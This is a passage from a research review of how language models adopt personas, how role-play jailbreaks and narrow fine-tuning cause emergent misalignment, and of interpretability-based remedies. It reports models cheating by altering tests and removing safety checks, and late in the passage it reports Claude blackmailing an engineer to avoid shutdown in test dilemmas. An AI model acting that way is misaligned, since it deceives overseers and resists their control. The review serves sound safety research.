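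The model therefore still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less of that difference reaches the point where the reply starts. Editing the activations at that point could restore refusal. However, edits meant to undo the effect of one part of the role-play prompt did not restore the ability to refuse selectively, because they also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

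The character may also contribute less to a role-play jailbreak than the name suggests. Adding the character's description to the rest of the prompt raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 points, so the rest of the prompt accounted for much of the jailbreak's effect. A jailbreak's success therefore does not reliably measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant. Measuring both the projection on the Assistant Axis and $\rho$ in the same replies would show whether the weakening depends on a change of character.

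Results from another set of models suggest that role-play and refusal need to be treated separately. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention heads. Role-play attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the role-play direction alone, 38.0% when they strengthened refusal alone, and 17.5% when they did both. In Mistral-7B, a transformer, doing both lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%. The role-play direction pointed away from refusal in every non-transformer tested but towards it in the transformers, so the relation between the two varies across chat models.

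### Speaking as a villain and acting like one

A model can call itself Voldemort and still refuse a harmful request. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore scored how deeply a model adopts a character separately from how the character affects its behaviour. The depth score measures whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so under pressure. The value drift score mainly measures whether the model's answers become more harmful.

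Researchers gave GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort in four ways: through examples in the conversation, a system prompt, and two kinds of fine-tuning. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. In one comparison, the version based on examples refused a harmful question, while the other three answered it. The model also adopted other characters deeply with little drift in its values. Value drift was near zero for Marie Curie, even when the model adopted her fully, and for Spiral, a mystical character that some GPT-4o users had encountered. Spiral scored 0.81 out of 1 for depth of adoption, but the model refused all 40 harmful requests.

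This resembles the difference between the angel and the demon, measured in behaviour instead of activations. One number can't measure both how fully a model has taken on a character and what that character is willing to do, because the two can vary separately.

The reverse combination, high value drift without a new identity, did not occur in the study. Berczi and colleagues take this to mean that behaviour doesn't change unless the model adopts the identity. But they tested deliberately induced, named characters, so their sample might not have included a model that keeps calling itself the Assistant while its values change. Most scores also rest on only eight answers per question.

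Models differ greatly in how easily they take on a character. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 as Voldemort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. Claude rarely refused the questions about identity and usually kept answering as the Assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character training is the reason.

The same group had earlier studied how a character takes over within a conversation. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), they added harmless facts about Hitler's life to the context of Llama 3.3 70B. The model switched abruptly as the number of facts grew, and with about six it identified as Hitler half of the time. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

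The simulator view predicts an abrupt switch if evidence for a character adds up on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, the projection fell steadily as Qwen became Aura. The abrupt switch and the steady fall need not conflict, because a smooth change inside the model can produce a sudden change in which character answers. Measuring the projection after each added fact would show whether the activations also jump.

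This study is weaker evidence than it seemed for Beckmann and Butlin's claim that a model has trouble leaving an "evil" region once a conversation has taken it there, because the study's results on reversal come from fine-tuned models. Giving GPT-4.1 examples of normal Assistant answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of fine-tuning but only 14% after five. In a reply to a reader, the researchers described the characters that arose from context alone as "largely role-play".

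### Beliefs are another kind of depth

Sturgeon and colleagues measured depth by whether a model defends its character's false beliefs. They had the model state such a belief, objected that many experts disagree, and checked whether it stood by the claim. The 15 characters they tested were ten historical figures and five typical people of a past era.

A Llama 3.3 70B model fine-tuned on answers in character gave the character's identity 98.4% of the time but defended the character's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time. When claims were true and the character would also have accepted them, it defended them 64.9% of the time. The model often gave up a false belief without leaving the role, for example by conceding the point while still speaking as Darwin. A more thorough method of character training, which teaches the model the character's worldview and has it describe itself as the character,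 raised the defence rate for false beliefs to 62.3%.

The activations changed less than the behaviour. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by 0.05, and the more thorough training raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment moved false claims about historical evil by 0.28, although it wasn't designed to teach a character.

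The depth of a role therefore has several parts too. Sturgeon and colleagues placed biographical facts in the conversation, as the Hitler experiment did, and found that this barely changed what the model represented as true. Yet the Hitler experiment changed how the same model answered moral questions, so the role affected the model's values more deeply than its beliefs. It is unclear which of these changes the Assistant Axis measures. Researchers could test this by having one open model play two versions of Voldemort, one that refuses harmful requests and one that doesn't, and comparing their projections on the axis. If the projections were the same, the axis would be measuring whose voice the model uses rather than what that character is prepared to do.

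## Whether fine-tuning shifts the character as a whole

Fine-tuning provides a different test from prompts and conversations because it changes a model's weights, not only its activations. If a few directions govern the Assistant's character, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour should push it along those directions and change how it behaves everywhere. If the character has many separate parts, the same training should change some and leave the others roughly as they were.

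### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model seemed to be responding to the intent behind the code.

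Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out how much the reported rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers from GPT-4o 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The training made a bad character more likely to answer, but it did not replace the Assistant outright, since most of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned even on the selected questions.

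Fine-tuning on wrong advice can have the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* with advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause the effect. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information about how a malicious speaker talks than thousands of written replies do. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bad character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

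However, the effect can be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training replies, a superficial feature, strongly affected how quickly a model seemed to recover. When Nadaf repeated the insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, the educational version produced at least as much misalignment (4.5% to 8.0%) as the malicious one (1.8% to 5.2%).

### One direction from several datasets

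Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest training that would still cause emergent misalignment. They used low-rank adapters, which keep a model's original weights and add a small trainable correction. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Their simplest adapter made a rank-one correction to a single weight matrix.

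Soligo and colleagues then computed the difference between a similar model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and ablating it made many differently trained models more aligned. Directions extracted from models trained on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This is the best evidence that narrow training moves models along a common direction. But they also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment, and some of the small adapters inside one broadly misaligned model seemed to specialise in particular kinds.

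Turner and colleagues also studied why a model learns to be bad in general when it could learn only to give bad medical advice. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, the training error falls faster and further when the model moves along a persona direction than when it learns the narrow habit. One likely reason is that the narrow habit requires the model both to give bad advice and to check that the question is about medicine. If every training question is about medicine, the check never improves the model's score, so training does not favour adding it.

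### When fine-tuning is the same as steering

It may seem odd that a change to the weights could act like a vector added to the activations. Suppose a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output that a layer adds to the residual stream. A rank-one adapter consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$, and changes the output to

$$Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b$$

For any input $x$, the adapter adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$, which is always a multiple of $b$. If $a \cdot x$ is about 2 for every token, the adapter adds about $2b$ each time, just as steering adds a fixed vector at every token. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if $b$ also lies along an existing persona direction, fine-tuning and steering with that direction are the same operation.

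$a \cdot x$ usually varies, so the adapter steers more strongly on some inputs than on others. A higher-rank adapter adds several such terms, each with its own $b$, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every matrix in the network. The rank-one result therefore shows that moving along one direction at one point in the network is enough to cause broad misalignment, but not that less restricted training works the same way. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the breadth of the misalignment depends on whether researchers use an adapter or full fine-tuning.

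If training acts like steering, movement along a persona vector should show which traits a model has picked up. According to Anthropic's summary of work by Chen and colleagues, it does, and the vectors can also predict the change before training starts. The researchers ranked real conversations by how much each should increase a trait, then fine-tuned models on the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked or a random sample. The highest-ranked conversations increased the trait more than the random sample did, and the lowest-ranked usually had the opposite effect. The method still worked after the researchers removed conversations that openly showed the trait. For instance, some of the conversations that raised sycophancy were requests for romantic role-play.

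In one case, training a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. The character may have shifted as a whole, or several traits could have changed separately at the same time. These are hard to distinguish because the trait vectors overlap, so a shift along one also raises the measurements along the others.

Nadaf tested whether the model needs such directions to become misaligned. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical replies, preceded by a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. The subspaces for different subjects were about 45 degrees apart, so they overlapped by roughly half. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the model's activations during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned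 answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is strong causal evidence for a few shared directions that exist before fine-tuning. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. A model that can't learn to give reckless advice has nothing to generalise, so the experiment does not show that the subspace is needed for the spread to other subjects as well as for learning the narrow behaviour.

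### Directions that do not transfer

Bad medical, financial and sporting advice are similar kinds of data, because in each a user asks what to do and gets a dangerous answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the common direction is still present when the data looks different. They repeated the extraction on models trained on code, and on models trained on the same content rewritten in another format, such as medical advice turned into code that encoded the same bad rules.

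| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

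The similarity between directions depended more on the format of the fine-tuning data than on its subject. The direction from medical advice was closer to one from a dataset about taste than to one from the same medical advice written as code. Ablating the medical model's own direction made the model less misaligned, whereas ablating the insecure-code direction made it more misaligned.

Some of this may come from how the direction was extracted. Changing the format roughly halved the rate of misalignment, and a difference of means is less reliable with few misaligned answers to average. The difference may also include differences in format between a model's good and bad answers. But ablating a badly estimated direction at right angles to the true one should have little effect, so noise doesn't easily explain the increase in misalignment. The general misalignment direction probably generalizes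 only across similar datasets.

Li and colleagues could also partly predict which questions would draw evil answers after training. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for individual prompts are probably less accurate than this figure suggests.

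They take this as evidence against the idea that the model has acquired an evil persona, since models told to be evil in a prompt showed no such pattern. The adapter formula suggests another explanation. With a fixed direction $b$, the amount of steering is $a \cdot x$, and training makes this large for inputs like the training data. The steering would therefore weaken as inputs became less like that data, even if its direction stayed the same. An instruction in the prompt applies to every question, so we wouldn't expect its effect to weaken in the same way. The distance result is therefore evidence about how training triggers the change, and the low cosines are better evidence that the change itself differs.

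### Ten features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pre-training text. They took the 1,000 features that became more active on 44 test questions, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The numbers in the table rank the features by how much their activation rose.

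| Feature | Text on which it is most active |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona (10) | Toxic speech by morally dubious characters |
| Sarcastic advice (89) | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
| Sarcasm and satire (31) | Sarcastic reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction (55) | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| "What not to do" (340) | Sarcastic reversals of common sense |
| Conflict in fiction (274) | Fan fiction from various series |
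| Other fiction and narration (401) | Stories of many genres |
| Understatement (249) | Stories that play down something important |
| Scathing review (269) | Snide reviews of films and experiences |
| First-person narrative (573) | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Adding any one of the ten made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The toxic persona had the strongest effect and made the replies sound like a comically evil character. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the main test detected any misalignment.

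The features also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with the general sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. The feature for sarcasm in fiction was the most effective at producing absurd answers. The ten features point in more similar directions than random features would, but these differences suggest that at least some of them are more than pieces of a single feature that was split.

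The fine-tuned models' behavior differed in ways that matched their active features. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm features and led to more absurd answers, whereas training on subtly wrong advice activated the understatement feature. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a wish for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No model's set of faults matched the effect of any single feature.

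Narrow training can make a model more deceptive without making it generally malicious. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks, for example by altering the tests that checked its work. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more likely to pretend it had used tools it didn't have, remove safety checks and make up facts about recent events. The toxic persona feature became somewhat more active, but steering with it did not increase the pretence about tools. Steering with a different feature, which is active on conversations in which one character deceives another, did increase it.

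### Predicting how far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of bad behaviour on the training subject relates to the amount on other subjects. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba. In some runs they trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and in others to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate, adapter size, amount of data and other settings, then had a judge model label replies on the training subject and on others such as cooking, home repair and finance.

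If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of bad replies on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, the results fit

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If the slope $\beta$ is 0.6, which is typical for unsafe advice, and $\alpha$ is −0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the other rate would be 54%.

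For each pair of subjects, all five models fell near the same line. In the 14 pairs that the researchers present as their main result, the line explained at least 90% of the variance. Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved a model along the line. The choice between full fine-tuning and adapters mattered little in the one model where the researchers compared them, with slopes within 0.13 of each other.

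A single shared direction would produce such a line. Let $s$ be how far training has moved the model along that direction, and suppose a reply on subject $d$ is bad whenever $g_d\,s$ plus standard normal noise exceeds a threshold $t_d$. The rate of bad replies is then $p_d = \Phi(g_d\,s - t_d)$, so $\Phi^{-1}(p_d) = g_d\,s - t_d$. Since $s$ is the same for both subjects, the two transformed rates lie on a line with slope $g_{\text{out}}/g_{\text{in}}$.

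But two separate directions would give the same line if both moved in proportion to the amount of training. The line shows that one quantity governs both rates, and that quantity could be how strongly the model has learned what it was trained on. Mukherjee and colleagues also found approximately linear relationships of this kind when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, a task unrelated to a bad character. The pattern may therefore reflect fine-tuning in general more than personas.

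The slope did depend on which layers the researchers trained. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. Among runs that had learned the lesson equally well, and gave unsafe replies at least half the time on the training subject, late-layer training typically led to 28 percentage points fewer unsafe replies on other subjects than early-layer training. So a model can learn a bad habit in ways that spread less, which would be surprising if the habit always had to pass through one shared direction. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

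They compared this with steering in Qwen2.5-14B. They took the difference between a misaligned version's activations on bad and good medical advice, then added it to the original model one layer at a time, at seven strengths. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers and little at early or late ones. The slope was noisy and had no consistent trend with depth, whereas under fine-tuning it fell almost steadily from early layers to late ones. So how well steering at a layer brings out a trait doesn't explain how far training at that layer will spread it.

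The researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the fifth model's average. The median was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points in both cases. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The worst, at −6.81, was OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where its rates varied so little that even moderate errors produced a very low score. OLMo also had a slope of only 0.16 from sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A line fitted to other models gives a useful first estimate for a new one, but a developer would still need to test the new model.

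"Unsafe" is also a broad label in this study. The main judge applied it to 25.4% of replies in a large sample about medicine and home repair, while only 4.3% met the stricter criteria of Betley and colleagues. Careless advice about medicine is also much closer to careless advice about wiring than insecure code is to praise for dictators. The study provides good evidence that a bad trait spreads between subjects in a regular way. This is compatible with the trait having one direction, but it provides little evidence about whether the Assistant's whole character has one.

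### Which faults appear together

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested all 104 resulting models for eight faults, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. For each fault, they measured the increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 70% to 85% counts as 0.5.

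The usual misalignment rate, based on the eight questions of Betley and colleagues, was a good guide to how much a model changed overall but a poor guide to which faults changed. When two models had identical rates, their scores on the fault where they differed most were typically 0.28 apart, four times what chance variation in the test questions would produce. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions but still raised discrimination by 0.18.

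Gemma 4 31B is the clearest case of one fault changing largely on its own. Its deception score rose by 0.425 on average, while none of the other seven fault scores rose by more than 0.066. The scale exaggerates this gap because the model already gave deceptive answers 70% of the time before training, and that rate rose by 12 percentage points. The judges also agreed with human labels less often on deception than on most other faults.

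A principal component analysis of the changes seems to support the single-direction view. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight faults increased together along it. The effective number of components, the measure that Qin and colleagues used for roles, was only 1.63. Most of the remaining variance was in deception and help with weapons of mass destruction.

However, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average effect before this analysis. This removed the average differences between datasets in which faults they cause. Those differences are a large part of what we would expect to see if training changed a character piece by piece. The remaining variation is mainly in how the eight models respond to the same data, and some models are much easier to corrupt than others. The average increase ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B.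 Repeating the analysis on the 13 dataset averages would be a more direct test, but it would have only 13 data points.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that ten components captured more than 60% of the variation in activations during misaligned responses. Ten is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation space, but well above one. The analysis covered only misaligned responses, so some of the components may reflect the topics of those responses rather than the assistant's character.

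### What happens to the rest of the Assistant

Nearly all of these studies measure bad behaviour. A model could become deceptive on every subject and still keep much of the Assistant's character, with responses that invite questions, use plain language and identify the model as an AI.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) suggests that some of the character weakens. Depending on the model and layer, fine-tuning changed the activation of 7% to 27% of dictionary features, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. So parts of the Assistant with no obvious link to bad advice also changed, as the single-direction view predicts. But a feature can become less active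 without the habit disappearing, so the six habit features that Danilov and colleagues found would be a better test. If misaligned models lost all six at about the same rate, that would be good evidence that the character moves as a whole.

The damage may also extend beyond the Assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift of the Assistant towards harmful characters from a loss of the model's ability to keep its characters apart. If the model had lost this ability, it would play a kind nurse and a cruel guard more alike than the original model did. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as each of its other characters would. If the Assistant still became harmful, the shift would not depend on the model losing its ability to keep characters apart.

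## What each view implies for keeping the character stable

A developer who wants a chat model to stay in character can correct its activations while it runs or train the character differently. Researchers who favour a single direction have built and tested a run-time correction. The simulator view suggests changing the training, and Anthropic has published results from doing this with its own models. Developers can use trait directions for either approach, but hardly anyone has tried to stabilise the Assistant feature by feature.

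### A floor under the Assistant Axis

If one direction controls how far a model is from the Assistant, the obvious remedy is to stop the projection on it from falling too low. Lu and colleagues call their version activation capping, although it sets a floor. At each chosen layer, they update the activation $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the floor. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the update adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Constant steering by $3v$ would have raised the second projection to 10 even though it needed no correction. Anthropic gives this as the reason for using a floor, since constant steering towards the Assistant risks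 making the model less capable.

The researchers set the floor using the projections of 912,000 replies, most of them in an assigned character. They tried four levels and chose the 25th percentile, which is roughly where the average default reply falls. They had to apply the floor at several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect, perhaps because later layers can undo a correction made at a single layer. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

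With these settings, role-play jailbreaks produced nearly 60% fewer harmful answers (roughly 50% fewer in Anthropic's summary). A 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working, depending on the model. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor using the same kind of jailbreak prompts they tested on, so the reduction may be smaller on new attacks.

Four standard tests checked for any loss of performance: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on school mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. The chosen settings did not lower overall performance, and some slightly improved it.

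They also replayed the user messages from the conversations in which the models had drifted. With the floor in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed they had discovered a conscious AI, and Llama recognised that a user talking about leaving the world behind was in distress. These cases are encouraging, but a real user would have responded to the new replies, so the conversation might have gone differently.

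### What a floor could suppress

The projection also falls in harmless conversations, such as when someone confides in the model or asks for writing in a distinctive voice. A floor on the projection applies in the same way to a novelist's request for a chapter narrated by a ghost and to a jailbreak that uses a ghost.

The chosen floor is also stricter than Anthropic suggests when it describes capping as leaving most behaviour untouched. About half of all default replies would be below a floor near their average, if they are spread evenly around it. Many of those corrections would be small, but role-play would change more. Lu and colleagues call a cap at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th, so their percentiles seem to count down from the Assistant end. If so, about three-quarters of the replies used for calibration were below the floor.

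The four tests would detect little of this side effect. The instruction-following test includes some requests for stories and poems, but scores only whether the reply meets checkable requirements, such as length or format. None of the tests scores the quality of the fiction or whether the model stays in a role. In the emotional intelligence test, the model judges how characters in a dialogue feel, which doesn't show whether its own replies have become colder. The replayed conversations are somewhat reassuring. Qwen still played the dealer in illegal financial information but steered the user towards legal alternatives, and it still comforted an isolated user while suggesting contact with other people. But the researchers picked these conversations because the original replies were harmful. A fairer test would use harmless requests and have people compare stories and supportive replies written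 with and without the floor.

Some of the side effects may be avoidable. Lu and colleagues applied the floor at every token, including those in the user's messages, where raising the projection may change how the model processes a message without correcting any drift. In Beckmann and Butlin's experiment, a floor applied only while the model was writing its replies was enough to keep their projection near the Assistant end.

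Apart from that experiment, there is little independent evidence about capping. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* calculated how an English floor would affect other languages but did not run the model with one. Its results with constant steering support using the direction to control the character, but they do not support the claim that a floor has no downsides.

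If the axis mainly captures the Assistant's manner, a floor could restore that manner without removing the harm. Some of the replies that Lu and colleagues published from their constant steering experiments fit this pattern. In one, Qwen was playing a human trafficker asked to explain how it chose its targets. When steered towards the Assistant, it adopted the tone of a recruitment handbook but still suggested places to find targets and mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable. In another, Llama was playing a scientist who ignores contrary evidence. When steered, it was more polite but still set out to design an experiment that would produce the desired result. These are selected examples, and most steered replies were harmless.

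### Correcting one trait at a time

A developer who thinks the character consists of several traits would monitor each one and correct only the trait that has changed. The same formula works for this, and replacing its minimum with a maximum turns the floor into a ceiling. A ceiling could, for example, stop the projection on a sycophancy vector from rising too high. This would leave a warm reply unchanged unless it also became sycophantic.

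Separate corrections can add up, though. Suppose a developer subtracts ten trait vectors of length 1. If they are all at right angles, the total push has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. If every pair has a cosine of 0.24, the average for the pairs that failed when Zeng and colleagues steered with both traits at once, the length is

$$\sqrt{10 + 90 \times 0.24} \approx 5.6$$

Ceilings reduce this problem because most would be inactive at any moment, but there seems to be no published test of many at once.

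Chen and colleagues subtracted a trait vector from models that had picked up the trait during fine-tuning. This reversed much of the change in character but also made the models less capable. One possible reason is that fine-tuning shifts some replies more than others. If it moved replies about medicine 4 units along the trait direction and replies about cooking only 1 unit, subtracting 4 everywhere would correct the medical replies but push the cooking replies to −3, a value the model had never produced.

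Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait *during* fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. They compare it to a vaccine. The arithmetic is simple. Let $s$ be how far the weights have learned to push activations along the trait direction, and suppose that the training replies fit best when the total push is 4. Ordinary training minimises

$$(s - 4)^2$$

and learns $s = 4$. If the researchers add 4 themselves, training minimises

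$$(s + 4 - 4)^2 = s^2$$

which is already at its lowest when $s = 0$. The weights have no reason to learn the trait, and it disappears when the steering stops. The amount matters, because adding only 3 would leave the weights to learn the remaining 1, while adding 6 would teach them −2.

Preventative steering kept the models well behaved when they were fine-tuned on data that would otherwise have made them evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge. It is probably the best remedy when fine-tuning data has a known flaw, because the model can still learn the rest of the data. By contrast, when Nadaf removed a shared subspace throughout fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

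But the developer has to know which trait to add. The steering also removes only the incentive to learn the trait along that direction. A model might still learn it another way, since the directions for misalignment from medical advice and from insecure code were almost at right angles in one model. GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive without the general malice that a vector for evil is meant to capture, so steering with that vector might have done little to protect them.

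### Turning features up and down

If the Assistant consists of many features, a developer could restore whichever part is missing. For example, if a model stayed helpful but claimed to be human, the developer would strengthen its AI identity feature and could keep its tone the same. This seems possible in principle, since Danilov and colleagues found features that changed a character's identity and its habits separately when used for steering.

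A simpler option is to act on the switch between detached and immersed speech. Subtracting the feature that sustains Immersive Simulation Mode could reduce theatrical drift without changing the other parts of the character. Monitoring that feature would take little more compute than one dot product per token.

However, the switch doesn't show whether the user wanted immersion. The launch feature appeared in over 90% of role-play samples and 7.7% of Assistant samples. If 5% of a service's replies were role-play and these rates held, only 38% of the replies the feature flagged would be role-play, and the rest would be default replies. A developer might want to catch some of those default replies, and the 7.7% rate would probably be lower with less emotional messages. Even so, the developer would need a separate way to tell whether the user had asked for a character.

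Acting on several features at once is harder. Danilov and colleagues steered with only one feature at a time. They did not test whether a correction lasts through a long conversation, how much it reduces harmful answers or how it affects the model's abilities. Removing a single feature rarely removed any of the Assistant's traits, so a harmful feature might also have copies that a developer would have to find and suppress together. A correction can use only the features in the dictionary, which may lack one for the Assistant's plain manner.

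The feature approach is better than the others for diagnosing drift. A developer can see from a fall in the projection on the Assistant Axis that something has changed, but a list of features can also show whether the change was in identity, tone or subject. There is little reason to prefer features for correcting drift until someone compares the two methods on the same drifting conversations.

### Reminding the model who is speaking

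On the simulator view, the text so far determines which character the network continues, so adding the right text should restore the Assistant. *ContextEcho* tested this after long programming sessions by inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens just before the next question. This moved all 23 models back towards the usual assistant manner. Compacting the conversation, which replaces earlier text with something shorter, did not reliably do so. Inserting an exchange requires no access to activations, so anyone building on a closed model can use this method.

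The result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely determines the projection of the next reply. It shares the floor's weakness, since *ContextEcho* scored the manner of the answers. An example of the Assistant's tone may restore that tone, but it is less clear that it would restore honesty or caution. A user trying to jailbreak the model can also keep adding text.

### Teaching the model a different Assistant

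A more lasting remedy is to change what the network learns about the Assistant during training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya et al., 2025) is an open version of this approach. It fine-tuned three open models on 11 characters, using written principles and text in which the model reflects on its own character. The trained characters withstood adversarial prompts better than characters produced with system prompts or activation steering.

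The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigates why Claude models sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, while the dilemmas gave the model tools and a goal of its own. The paper's explanation is that, without training for this situation, the model treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in such stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

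The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the tests, keeping only replies in which it behaved well. Misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The same kind of training on replies in which the model reasoned openly about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to 1%.

They then got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset (3 million tokens instead of 85 million) in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model trained on it also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. How the replies were written mattered more than the advice setting. In the last step, Claude rewrote each reply to match its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

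The persona selection model easily explains this result. If a character ignores the chance to blackmail someone, the reply is weak evidence about who is speaking, because a principled character and an inattentive one could both have written it. If the character considers blackmail and explains why it would be wrong, the reply points to a particular kind of character. But the model may simply have had little to learn from the first set of replies, because it wrote them itself and already behaved well 78% of the time.

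The same experiments are awkward for the single-direction view. If all good behaviour lay along one direction, training the model to resist blackmail should have improved it everywhere, much as bad medical advice makes a model worse on other subjects. Instead, training on the dilemmas improved the test scores without improving the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

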